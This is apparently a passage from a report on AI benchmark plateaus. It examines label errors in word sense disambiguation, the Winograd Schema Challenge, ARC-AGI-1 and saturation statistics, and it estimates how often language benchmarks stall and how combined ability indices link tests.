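In the first case, the annotators err independently and never make the same mistake, so they agree only when both are right (0.894 × 0.894 = 0.80). A vote removes most of these errors, and a faultless system can score far above the agreement rate. In the second case, the annotators choose at random between two reasonable answers, so a vote does not help. A faultless system also has to guess, and it matches the key on half of the ambiguous words. A system could still pass 80% if annotators tend to prefer one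 of the two senses and it learns which.

Some researchers had made this point long before 2020. In *The Basque task* (2002), Agirre, Garcia and colleagues described a contest in which annotators agreed on 75% of words before settling their differences, and the best system also scored 75%. They argued that the match was misleading and that agreement was not a real upper bound. *Cross-lingual Annotation Projection for Semantic Roles* (2014) studied the related task of labelling who did what to whom in a sentence. It used 84% agreement as an upper bound but warned that a perfect system should be able to beat it.

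A more direct test is to score an expert's answers against a carefully checked key. Philippov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Meconi and others that did this on 400 words. The expert scored 91.25% and GPT-4o scored 82.5%. Only one expert took the test, but the standard error of the expert's score is about 1.4 points, so the result is hard to reconcile with a ceiling of 80%.

The plateau continued after 2020. On a corrected version of the test, one of the best specialised systems, from 2021, scored 83.0% and GPT-4o scored 83.2%. Philippov and colleagues then corrected the test further. They used a panel of AI models to pick out suspicious labels and had three lexicographers review each one independently, changing a label only if at least two agreed. They changed 211 labels and removed 56 questions that had no good answer. On the new version, the best model scored 95.6%, and the top models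 from three developers were too close to separate.

They conclude that the labels, rather than the models, had come to limit scores. A small system they trained and released shows how much the answer key can matter. It scored 83.6% on the original test, 87.4% on the first corrected version and 90.5% on their own version. These gains slightly overstate the effect, because the first two versions do not contain exactly the same questions, and because the same AI model helped label the system's training data and flag suspicious labels in the test.

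Still, switching to the new answer key raised the small system's score by only about three points, while the best model's 95.6% is 12 points above GPT-4o's 83.2%. Unless the corrections helped the frontier models far more than the small system, most of that gap must come from the frontier models being much better at the task than GPT-4o was.

The 95% figure may also be too high, because the lexicographers reviewed only the labels that the panel had flagged. If the models made the same mistake as the original key, nobody would have checked it, and their answer would still count as correct. Most of the paper's authors work for Glite, a company that needs to label word senses in large amounts of text.

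Errors in the training labels also caused part of the plateau. Philippov and colleagues used frontier models to relabel the standard training text, then retrained three systems from 2020 and 2021 without changing their design. Scores rose by several points, even on tests they had not relabelled.

Some of the remaining disagreement does look like real ambiguity. On the hardest words, the three lexicographers agreed with a kappa of only 0.54. Merging WordNet's closest senses raised both their agreement and the models' accuracy. So the second column of the table probably describes a small group of difficult words, while slips and fixable errors explain more of the rest.

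### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2010, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed an alternative to the Turing test, made of pairs of sentences that differ by one word. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large," most readers know at once that "it" is the trophy. If "large" becomes "small", "it" is the suitcase. Since changing one word changes the answer, simple tricks such as picking the nearest noun should work only half the time. The test's creators thought a program would need common sense to do better.

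*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) recounts the history of the test, on which people score around 95% and guessing gives 50%. The only contest, held in 2016, used 60 similar pronoun problems from published texts. The best of the six systems entered scored 58%, with a standard error of about six points because there were so few questions. Most of the others relied on facts that their developers had added for the published examples, and did no better than chance on new ones.

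*Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result on the full set of 285 sentences to 2018, with a score of 57.1%. Even that score was weak evidence of progress, because the best of ten systems guessing at random would do at least as well about one time in twelve.

The plateau ended within about a year. In May 2019, Kocijan and others reached 72.5% on a 273-sentence version with a language model pretrained on large amounts of ordinary text. In November, another team reached 90.1% with a larger model of the same kind, after extra training on similar problems.

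Some people had expected this in 2011. The natural-language researcher Ed Hovy told one of the test's creators that a smart graduate student could probably solve it with the right resources. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when his system became the first to do much better than chance. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned that the test would attract clever tricks that solved the sentences without understanding.

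Kocijan and colleagues conclude that Hofstadter was right. One problem was that a program could solve some of the sentences by word association. In "the tree fell down and crashed through the roof", followed by a remark about getting "it" repaired, a program can pick the roof because roofs and repairs are often mentioned together. A 2018 study found this weakness in 37 of the 273 sentences. A program that solved those 37 and guessed the rest would score about 57%, almost exactly the score that counted as a breakthrough in 2018.

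This weakness cannot explain the 90.1% score. Even if the winning model got all 37 of the easy sentences right, it must also have solved about 89% of the others. Elazar and colleagues, in a 2021 study that Kocijan's paper cites, suggest that scores were high because the marking was too lenient, the sentences still contained subtler clues, and the models' training text contained some of the relevant knowledge or reasoning. When they adjusted the test for these problems, the models' scores dropped substantially.

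The second team, which reached 90.1%, had also built WinoGrande, a collection of similar problems written by crowd workers. It is much larger than the original set of a few hundred sentences, but Kocijan and colleagues write that many of its items are flawed and break Levesque's rules. Good items were slow to write; Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the original ones, managed about three an hour.

The creators had treated success on the test as evidence of common sense, and several of them now reject that link. Davis and another creator of the test co-wrote the paper with Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, so a sceptical verdict is unsurprising. But the drop in scores on the adjusted tests supports that verdict. The end of the plateau reflected a real advance in resolving pronouns, but it is much weaker evidence of an advance in common sense.

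### ARC-AGI-1

François Chollet published ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 to test how well programs handle problems they could not have prepared for. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets two attempts. Language models receive the grids as text, with a number for each colour.

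Two people who tried the private test set scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every puzzle. The effective ceiling was therefore close to 100%, and programs scored far below it. The scores below come from a private set of 100 puzzles, a "semi-private" set of 100 that the organisers show only to commercial models, and a public set of 400.

| Date | System | Score | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
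| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | Public |
| 2020 | Winner of the first contest | 20% | Private |
| 2023 | MindsAI | 33% | Private |
| 2024 | GPT-4o, asked directly | 5% | Semi-private |
| 2024 | GPT-4o, writing thousands of programs | 43% | Semi-private |
| Nov 2024 | MindsAI | 55.5% | Private |
| Dec 2024 | o3 preview, 6 attempts at reasoning | 75.7% | Semi-private |
| Dec 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 attempts at reasoning | 87.5% | Semi-private |
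| Apr 2025 | o3 as released, medium setting | 53% | Semi-private |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | Semi-private |
| Jul 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | Semi-private |

The scores up to November 2024 come from Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024), in *ARC Prize 2024*. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, published the o3 results in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) and *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). Opus 4.6's score is from the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), and Opus 5's is from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

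Whether the years before 2024 count as a plateau depends on which systems are included. Language models that simply answered the puzzles gained five points in four years. The overall record, set by programs built for the test, rose 13 points between 2020 and 2023. The starting score also depends on which puzzles are used. The 2020 winner scored 20% on the private puzzles, but the survey lists its score on the public ones as 39%.

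Chollet and colleagues blamed the slow progress on developers' focus on building ever larger models that learned from ever more data. Once trained, these models could not adapt to a new kind of puzzle while solving it. In their view, progress towards general intelligence had stalled. Over the same period, the best MMLU score rose from under 50% to 86%, so models were improving at some tasks. Chollet and colleagues would reply that MMLU rewards knowledge a model can learn in advance, which ARC-AGI-1 was designed to exclude.

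Their own data also suggest that the early record understated what programs could do. Between them, the entries in the 2020 contest solved 49% of the private puzzles, although the winner solved only 20%. A program combining the entries would have needed a way to choose between their answers, so 49% is the most it could have scored. But much of the progress up to 2024 could in principle have come from combining methods that already existed.

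#### The prize and the end of the plateau

The contests of 2020, 2022 and 2023 offered $220,000 in total, so people had already been trying to raise the score. In June 2024, Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched ARC Prize, which offered $600,000 to the first team to reach 85% on the private puzzles and $125,000 in smaller prizes. Over the next five months, 1,430 teams submitted 17,789 entries. The record rose from 33% to 55.5%, but nobody won the main prize.

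MindsAI held the record before and after the contest. Its method, called test-time training, briefly retrains a model on each puzzle's examples before the model answers. Two researchers had been using the method on these puzzles since 2023, so the idea predates the prize. The prize attracted other teams, and several developed their own versions even though MindsAI kept its code private.

Ryan Greenblatt's entry used an existing model, GPT-4o, which scored 5% when asked for the answer directly. Greenblatt had it write thousands of short programs for each puzzle, kept the ones that worked on the examples, and scored 43%. The low scores of language models before 2024 were therefore partly due to how people used them.

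So the plateau had already ended when OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering, in December. o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles, 22 points above the previous best of 53.6%. That gap is too large to attribute to chance, even on 100 puzzles. To reach that score, o3 used about 335,000 tokens (fragments of words) per puzzle. The version that scored 87.5% used 172 times as much computing power, or about 57 million tokens per puzzle.

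ARC Prize now puts the cost at $26 per puzzle for the cheaper run and $4,560 for the more expensive one, and says a person would do a puzzle for about $5. The o3 prices are estimates, because OpenAI never sold this version of the model, and they have changed. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, quoted $6,677 for the cheaper run on the 400 public puzzles, but ARC Prize's page now gives $66,772. At the $80 per million tokens that ARC Prize says it uses, the total should be about $8,900, so the $66,772 probably reflects an older price.

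o3 also had an advantage that the earlier language models may not have had. OpenAI had trained it on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no untrained version to compare it with. The model that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different one, without that direct training and with less computing power for each answer. It scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on medium. On high, it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles, so ARC Prize did not count the result. Anyone tracking only models that the public could use would have seen a much smaller jump.

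High scores later became cheap. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports that Opus 4.6 reached 93.0% at $1.88 per puzzle, while o3's 87.5% had cost an estimated 2,000 times as much or more. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed new models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that had all scored 98.5%. Models with unrelated weaknesses would rarely tie like this, so they are probably all failing the same one or two puzzles. The test is saturated whether those puzzles are faulty or just unusually hard.

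Some of the later gains may come from training on similar puzzles. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the test's colour codes correctly in its reasoning, although nothing in the prompt explained them. They infer that the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training. They also argue that the public and private puzzles are similar enough for this to help, though they could not say by how much.

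The same report describes a network that scored 45% with only 7 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. GPT-3 had 175 billion and scored 0%. The smaller network would have been easy to train in 2020, so at least for scores up to 45%, researchers had lacked a method rather than computing power.

### What an observer could have known at the time

In 2006, someone wondering why taggers were stuck at 97% could have found the answer in public documents. The Treebank's creators had published an estimate of its error rate and figures for how often annotators disagreed, and Ratnaparkhi had reported the inconsistent labels. Reading through 100 errors, as Manning did a few years later, would have needed no new technology and would have shown that better taggers could gain very little when scored against the existing labels.

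The supposed limit in word sense disambiguation was almost as easy to check. By 2002, Agirre and colleagues had explained why agreement between annotators is not an upper bound on scores. An expert could have taken the test at any point, and a score around 90% would have ruled out a ceiling of 80%. It would have been harder to measure how much the faulty training labels were lowering scores. Philippov and colleagues measured this effect by relabelling the training text with models far better than any that existed during the plateau.

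For the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2016, the observer would have known that people scored about 95% and the best of six systems 58%, so the systems were far below the ceiling. The low score suggested that nobody had a working method. But six entries and 60 questions are weak evidence of what was possible, and nobody could have told from the scores that a solution was three years away. Hovy's guess, though only a guess in 2016, predicted what happened better than the scores did.

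An observer of ARC-AGI-1 in early 2024 would have had much more evidence. People could solve almost every puzzle, several contests had drawn serious attempts, and bigger language models had barely helped. This suggested that a method was missing, and in 2020 Chollet had described a promising one, in which a neural network guides a search through possible programs. Nobody could tell from the scores how well existing models would do with such a method. GPT-4o's score of 5% seemed to reflect its ability until Greenblatt tested the model this way.

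## How often benchmarks stand still

One way to judge a flat curve is by the base rate, which is how often comparable benchmarks have plateaued before. If 30 of 100 had stood still for two years with headroom left, 30% would be a sensible first estimate of the chance that the next one would do the same. Two large studies contain percentages that look like base rates for plateaus, but both measure something else. In a direct count, none of eight well-known language benchmarks plateaued in its first two years, although eight cases are too few to rule out a fairly high rate.

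### The shapes of 1,079 curves

Ott and colleagues took their data from Papers With Code, a public repository of benchmark results. They included 3,765 benchmarks, of which 2,447 test computer vision and 1,318 test language. For each measure of performance on each benchmark, they traced the successive records as a curve and kept only the curves with at least five entries over at least a year. This left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks.

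To compare the curves by shape, they first gave every day the value of the latest record. They then rescaled each curve so that it ran from 0 at its lowest value to 1 at its highest, and stretched or squeezed all the curves to the same length. Finally, a self-organising map, a type of neural network that places similar items close together, sorted the curves into three groups:

| Shape | Curves | Share |
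|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early levelling-off | 378 | 35% |
| Flat, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

Neither the second share, the third share, nor their sum is the rate of plateaus. The Decoder's *Are we running out of AI benchmarks?*, a news article about an earlier version of the study, reported that a majority of benchmarks quickly stagnate or reach saturation. In the published version, only 35% of the curves level off early.

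None of these shares is a base rate for plateaus, mainly because the rescaling removes both the length of a flat stretch and the size of the gain. Suppose one benchmark's record climbs evenly from 20% to 80% in a year, and another's climbs evenly from 96.9% to 97.5% in 19 years, roughly the total gain in part-of-speech tagging between 2000 and 2019. The rescaled curves are identical, and both count as steady growth. Similarly, a curve in the third group could have been flat for ten months or ten years.

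The rescaling also hides how much room for improvement was left, because every curve ends at 1 whether its last record was 40% or 99%. The second group therefore mixes benchmarks that reached their effective ceiling with benchmarks that stopped far below it.

The five-entry rule probably removes many of the longest plateaus, because a benchmark has no curve to sort if nobody ever beat its first result. Only 17% of the 3,765 benchmarks had a curve, and almost half had results from fewer than three dates.

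Papers With Code also lacks many records. To estimate how many, Ott and colleagues picked 20 datasets at random and found 7,595 papers that introduced or cited them. They read 365 of these papers, and 14 reported a new record. That implies about 291 record-setting papers in the full set, but the repository had only 95, or about a third. Since the estimate is based on only 14 papers, the true coverage could be anywhere from about 20% to 54%. A missing record makes a curve look flat for longer and then jump further, so gaps in the data can produce the third shape.

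A benchmark's record scores don't show whether anyone was trying to beat them. When Ott and colleagues classified benchmarks year by year, they put tests on which new models fell short of the record in the same category as tests that nobody ran. Many language benchmarks were in that category from 2019 onwards, but no established language task stopped producing records altogether. This suggests that researchers were often moving to other tests of the same skill.

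The shares might also differ for language benchmarks alone. Nearly two thirds of the benchmarks test vision, and none of the three curves Ott and colleagues use to illustrate the shapes comes from a language test.

### One-year gains in the AI Index

The AI Index, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, avoids one of these problems by measuring gains over a fixed period. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* compares the 2022 record with the previous year's on 23 benchmarks in vision, language, speech and game-playing. The median gain was 4% over the year, compared with 42.4% since each benchmark's launch. The one-year gain was below 5% on 16 of the 23 benchmarks.

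These are relative changes, so a rise from 90% to 91% counts as a gain of 1.1%, while a rise from 10% to 11% counts as 10%. Benchmarks with high scores will therefore nearly always seem to improve slowly. Some had little room left to improve. For example, the best score on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, rose by 0.1 points to 91.0%. Identifying stalls would also require knowing each benchmark's effective ceiling.

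The AI Index's published set of benchmarks probably understates how many stood still in 2022. In Stanford HAI's interview *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), Vanessa Parli of the AI Index said that the team had analysed some 50 benchmarks and published just over 20. The team left out some of the others because they showed so little progress. For example, it dropped SQuAD 1.1 and SQuAD 2.0, two popular reading comprehension tests, because nobody had set a new record.

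### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation on 29 (48%) of 60 text benchmarks, most of which are still in regular use. This is the most recent of the large counts, and it covers only language models. Its implications for stalls depend on how the saturation index works.

The index compares the best model's score, s₁, with the fifth-best model's, s₅. It has three steps:

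SE = √( (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n_eff )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores, and R is the gap measured in standard errors. S is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. As in the discussion of MMLU, n_eff is the square root of n, the actual number of questions.

Suppose the best model scores 92% on MMLU and the fifth-best scores 90%. The table compares the result with what the full number of questions would give:

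| | With n_eff = √n | With the full n |
|---|---|---|
| Questions used in the formula | 118 | 14,042 |
| SE | 3.7 points | 0.34 points |
| R | 0.54 | 5.9 |
| S | 0.75 | practically 0 |
| Band | High | Very low |

The same two scores can therefore put MMLU in the second-highest of the five bands or in the lowest.

MMLU is typical. The 18.3% of benchmarks that kept their band under the full number of questions is about the share expected if each moved to one of the five bands at random. Comparing the first model with the third instead of the fifth left 48.3% in the same band. The order of the benchmarks was much more stable, with rank correlations of about 0.9 (1 means an identical order). So the index is reasonably good for judging which of two benchmarks separates its top models better, but the figure of 29 out of 60 depends heavily on the exponent.

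The bands also differ from the usual significance test. A benchmark counts as highly saturated when S is at least 0.7, which means the gap is smaller than 0.6 standard errors. The usual test treats two models as indistinguishable until the gap reaches 1.96 standard errors, where S is only 0.02. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, the first and fifth models were 11.4 points apart, which gave S = 0.22. Akhtar and colleagues describe the benchmark as still separating models well, but the gap was only 1.23 of their standard errors, so by their own criterion the top models were statistically indistinguishable.

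The same scores give a higher S on a smaller test. With 500 questions instead of 14,042, scores of 92% and 90% give S = 0.95. Akhtar and colleagues report that larger tests are less saturated, and recommend that designers write more questions. More questions make it easier to tell models apart, but part of this finding comes from the formula, which gives larger tests a lower S even when the scores are the same.

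### What the index can say about a stall

The index measures how close the top models' scores are to each other, but not how close they are to the effective ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues define that ceiling as the highest score any model has reached, so the best model is at the ceiling by definition. A high value of S can therefore mean either saturation or stagnation.

Their examples include both. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gave S = 0.92. LiveBench, a test with regularly updated questions, had S = 0.99, although its best models scored only about 79%. They accept that this looks more like stagnation than a solved task, but they count both benchmarks towards the 29.

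GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions, is a less obvious case. The top five models scored between 82.9% and 87.7%. The formula gives S = 0.80 with the 564 questions that Akhtar and colleagues list for the test. The full GPQA has only 448 questions, and a smaller count would make S higher. The benchmark therefore counts as highly saturated even though the best score is about 12 points below 100%. Only an estimate of the effective ceiling could show how much of that gap is headroom.

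The index also doesn't account for time. Suppose the record on Tidewater, the invented test of shipping law, stays at 70% for two years while the fifth-best model stays at 55%. S is 0.33 throughout the stall. If five developers release almost identical models in one month, S will be close to 1 even if a sixth developer breaks the record a week later.

Computing the index repeatedly could still help. If S rose while the record stayed flat, that would show that other developers were catching up with the leader without passing it. Unlike a flat record alone, this would be evidence that people were still trying. Akhtar and colleagues list this kind of tracking as future work, partly because it could distinguish real saturation from temporary plateaus.

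### Age, private test sets and other explanations

Akhtar and colleagues found more saturation among the oldest benchmarks than the youngest. Saturation was high or very high on 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old. The average saturation index was 0.51 for the youngest group, 0.52 for the middle group and 0.60 for the oldest.

They acknowledge that this trend is modest and not statistically significant. If the youngest and oldest groups each contain about 20 benchmarks, the standard error of the difference between them is about 15 points, which is larger than the difference. Age and the number of questions are the two most consistent predictors in a larger statistical model, but that model uses many properties to explain only 60 cases, so it may fit some of the noise.

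The comparison also uses benchmarks of different ages instead of following the same ones over time. Old tests that developers abandoned rarely have up-to-date leaderboards, so most of them are missing from the sample. The number of young benchmarks already saturated by this measure may be the more striking result.

The study's best-known finding is that private test sets, whose questions the organisers keep secret, do not slow saturation. In their conference slides, Akhtar and colleagues call the protective effect of private sets a myth. The evidence is weak, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, the 95% interval for the saturation rate among private benchmarks would run from 7% to 93%, which is compatible with a large protective effect, no effect, or a harmful one.

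Private sets also serve a different purpose, to stop models from learning the answers in advance. They can do this even if the top models have similar scores, since developers can all build models that are good at a task without seeing the questions.

The other comparisons include more benchmarks. The 28 multiple-choice tests were about as saturated as the 31 tests with open answers. English-only tests were more saturated than multilingual ones, but they were also 16 months older on average, which explains most of the difference. Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. A benchmark's citation count made no clear difference once Akhtar and colleagues allowed for age.

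They also found documented problems, such as wrong answers or contamination, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks. Anyone counting plateaus would therefore have to check for a lowered ceiling in most cases.

### A direct count

Estimating how often benchmarks plateau requires a group of benchmarks chosen without regard to whether their scores stalled, a fixed period, and a check that scores still had room to improve. Part-of-speech tagging, word sense disambiguation, the Winograd Schema Challenge and ARC-AGI-1 do not qualify because they were chosen for discussion due to their long flat stretches, so including them would inflate the estimate.

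The count below covers eight well-known language benchmarks released since 2018, each over its first two years. A plateau here means that the frontier score started with at least ten points of headroom and gained less than three points in those two years. Because a frontier score never falls, one score within the period that is at least three points above the starting score is enough to rule out a plateau, even if the scores in between are missing.

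| Benchmark | Released | Early best score | Later best score | Plateau in first two years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 2018 | Below human level | Above human level within about a year | No |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 2018 | Below human level | Above human level within about a year | No |
| SuperGLUE | 2019 | Below human level | Above human level by early 2021 | No |
| ReClor | 2020 | About 63% | 80.6% in 2022 | No |
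| MMLU | 2020 | 48.9% | 67.6% in March 2022 | No |
| MATH | 2021 | 6.9% | 50.3% in June 2022 | No |
| GPQA Diamond | 2023 | 38.8% | 87.7% in 2025 | No |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2025 | 13.4% | 44.7% in April 2026 | No |

GLUE and SuperGLUE are collections of language-understanding tasks, and ReClor uses logic questions from law-school entrance exams. Ruder's *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking* gives the timing for GLUE and SQuAD 2.0, and The Decoder gives it for SuperGLUE. ReClor's scores come from Stanford HAI. Akhtar and colleagues list the early score for MATH and both scores for GPQA Diamond. The later MATH score comes from Minerva, a Google model that answered each problem many times and took the most common answer. Lee reports both scores for Humanity's Last Exam.

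The first three rows are less certain than the rest, because they show only that models passed the human score. The gain could have been under three points if the first models were already within three points of human level, but that is unlikely for tests designed to be difficult. The smallest gain among the other five is about 18 points, so no reasonable threshold would change the answer.

A ninth candidate, aNLI, tests whether a model can pick the most likely explanation for a pair of events. It appeared in 2019, and no model beat the human score of 92.9% until 2022. The count excludes aNLI because, without the best score for each year in between, we can't tell whether the record rose steadily or stood still.

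MMLU and MATH scores were also well below their ceilings at the start of each benchmark's third year, and neither benchmark plateaued in the next two years. The best MMLU score rose from about 75% in 2022 to at least 88.7% in 2024. The best MATH score rose from about 50% to more than 98% by 2025, though the later score is on the MATH-500 subset.

Some older tests are harder to classify. On SST-5, models rate sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale. The record in 2022, nine years after the test appeared, was 59.8%. Readers can reasonably disagree about whether a sentence is "positive" or "very positive", so the effective ceiling could be much lower than 100%, and the headroom much smaller than the apparent 40 points. Until someone estimates that ceiling, SST-5 is not evidence for or against a plateau.

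### How much eight cases can show

Finding no plateaus among eight benchmarks does not mean that plateaus never happen. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of finding none among n benchmarks is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

| Benchmarks checked, with no plateau found | Highest compatible rate |
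|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |

Even if none of ten benchmarks plateaued, the true rate of plateaus could be as high as one in four. Bringing that upper limit below 5% would take about 60 independent cases without a plateau.

A single plateau would change the estimated rate a great deal. The obvious candidate is ARC-AGI-1, if only language models that answer the puzzles directly are considered. Their best score rose by five points in the four years from 2020, so it must have risen by less than three points in at least one two-year half of that period. Adding this case to the count would give one plateau in nine, or 11%, with an upper limit of 43%. It should be left out because of how it was chosen, but it proves that the true rate is above zero.

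#### Benchmarks that share the same models

The eight benchmarks are not independent, because the same few models set the records on many of them. In 2022, for example, Google built its record-setting models for MMLU and MATH (Flan-PaLM and Minerva) from the same underlying model, PaLM. If Google had delayed PaLM by a year, both records might have stood still. The flat scores of 2023 were also connected, because a single model, Google's Gemini Ultra, was roughly level with GPT-4 on several tests.

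Statisticians allow for this by calculating how many independent cases a group of related ones is worth. If every pair of benchmarks has the same correlation ρ, the usual approximation is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With eight benchmarks and an illustrative correlation of 0.3, this comes to 2.6 independent cases. If the benchmarks always stalled together, the correlation would be 1 and all eight would count as one case.

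Another approach is to count periods instead of benchmarks. The years from 2018 to 2026 contain four separate two-year periods, and the table has no sign of a general two-year stall in any of them. That is compatible with a stall rate of up to 53% per period. This limit is the better one for estimating how likely language models as a whole are to stop improving. For a single benchmark, the answer lies somewhere between the two limits, since a benchmark can also stall for reasons specific to it.

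#### Which benchmarks become well known

The eight benchmarks are all famous, and a benchmark may become famous only if models improve on it. Developers like to report tests on which their new models do better, and researchers may lose interest in a test if every model scores near zero for years. Ott and colleagues found that almost half of the benchmarks in their data had results from fewer than three dates. Some of those tests may have been too hard for the models of the time, but there are too few results to tell.

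Researchers also replace tests when scores get high. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024* lists six challenging new benchmarks from 2023, including SWE-bench for programming, and links them to saturation on older tests such as SQuAD and SuperGLUE. This keeps attention on tests with room for quick gains. Forecasters asking about little-used benchmarks should therefore expect flat records to be more common than the count suggests, partly because fewer people will be trying to beat them.

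The period the benchmarks come from also matters. Ruder notes that programs took more than 15 years to pass human performance on the classic benchmarks MNIST (handwritten digits) and Switchboard (telephone speech), but only about a year on GLUE and SQuAD 2.0. Including older benchmarks would add cases, but from a time when progress was slower and fewer people worked on the problems. A forecaster has to choose between a small recent sample and a larger one that may no longer apply.

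#### A starting estimate

A rate of zero is a poor estimate when the sample is this small. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction, adds one to the number of events and two to the number of cases. The estimated rate is then (0 + 1) / (8 + 2), or 10%, for eight benchmarks with no plateau, and (0 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 17%, for four periods with no general stall.

A reasonable starting estimate is therefore that a prominent new language benchmark with plenty of headroom has a 10% to 17% chance of a two-year plateau. This estimate is rough and should change with evidence about the particular benchmark. For example, it should be higher if strong new models have repeatedly failed to beat the record.

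Shorter stalls are more common. MMLU's best score did not rise in the first 15 months after the test's release, when the test had more than 40 points of headroom. So at least one of the eight benchmarks stalled for a full year, though none had a plateau. The true number could be higher, because a flat stretch between two scores taken a year or more apart can go undetected.

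## The slowdown reported in 2024 and the combined indices

Scores on a single benchmark can stall while models keep improving elsewhere, but in November 2024 news reports claimed that progress in language models as a whole was slowing. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The reports were probably right about pretraining, but they were a poor guide to later progress because developers had already found another way to improve their models.

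The previous 18 months gave the claim some support. The best score on MMLU had hardly moved, and GPT-4 held first place for roughly a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a combined index that the research group Epoch AI estimates from about 40 benchmarks.

METR's time horizons show a similar lull. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. On the task set that METR (2026) introduced in January 2026, GPT-4's first version has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and its November 2023 version 3.6. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, has a horizon of five or six minutes. That is less than one doubling in 14 months, while the average since 2019 is a doubling every seven months. But the estimates are rough. GPT-4's interval runs from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes, so the true gain could have been much larger or close to zero.

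The claim of a slowdown is strongest when limited to pretraining. OpenAI later published its own measurements of log-perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text it has not seen. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure, although almost three years separate them. This suggests that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

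OpenAI admits that it used little held-out text for these measurements, and the figures may not correct for a change in how its models split text into tokens. GPT-4o's tokens are longer on average than GPT-4's, and a longer token is harder to predict. Without a correction, the newer models would look worse than they are.

Progress elsewhere soon picked up. OpenAI had released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, two months before the reports of a slowdown. In February 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached a time horizon of 60 minutes, about three and a half doublings beyond GPT-4o, which was released nine months earlier. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated that the doubling time was about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, compared with 210 days historically. Greenblatt had thought progress in 2025 could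 be even faster, and noted that there were no very large jumps that year.

### How a combined index joins different tests

A test cannot separate models that are all too strong or all too weak for it, so any single test covers only part of a long trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a joint paper by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind researchers, combines tests of different difficulty to place about 200 models on one scale.

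The method uses an S-shaped curve for each test:

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the test's difficulty, and a is a slope that sets how quickly scores rise as ability passes difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The log-odds of the score are a(θ − b), which adds a slope to the scale used earlier for Tidewater, the invented shipping-law test.

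Suppose Tidewater gets a harder successor, Deepwater. Four models appear a year apart, and the table gives their rescaled scores.

| Model | Tidewater | Deepwater | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50.0% | Not run | 0 |
| B | 88.1% | 11.9% | 2 |
| C | 98.2% | 50.0% | 4 |
| D | Not run | 88.1% | 6 |

We first fix the scale by giving Tidewater a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The abilities of A, B and C are then the log-odds of their Tidewater scores, which are 0, 2 and 4.

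B and C also took Deepwater. From B to C, ability rises by 2 and the log-odds on Deepwater also rise by 2, from −2 to 0, so Deepwater's slope is 1. C scores 50% on it, so its difficulty equals C's ability, which is 4.

We can now place D on the scale without a Tidewater score. Its log-odds on Deepwater are 2, so its ability is 6, which is 2 above the test's difficulty. Ability has risen by 2 every year, although the yearly gains on Tidewater alone would have shrunk from 38 points to less than 2.

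With real data, a computer estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best reproduce the known scores. The trend can then continue after any one test saturates, as long as some models have scores on both the old and new tests.

Errors also enter through those overlaps. If C had scored 99.0% on Tidewater instead of 98.2%, its ability would be 4.6, Deepwater's slope would be 0.77, and D's ability would be 7.2. A change of less than one point on an old test would have raised D's estimated ability by a fifth, even though D never took that test. Using many overlapping tests reduces this problem but does not remove it.

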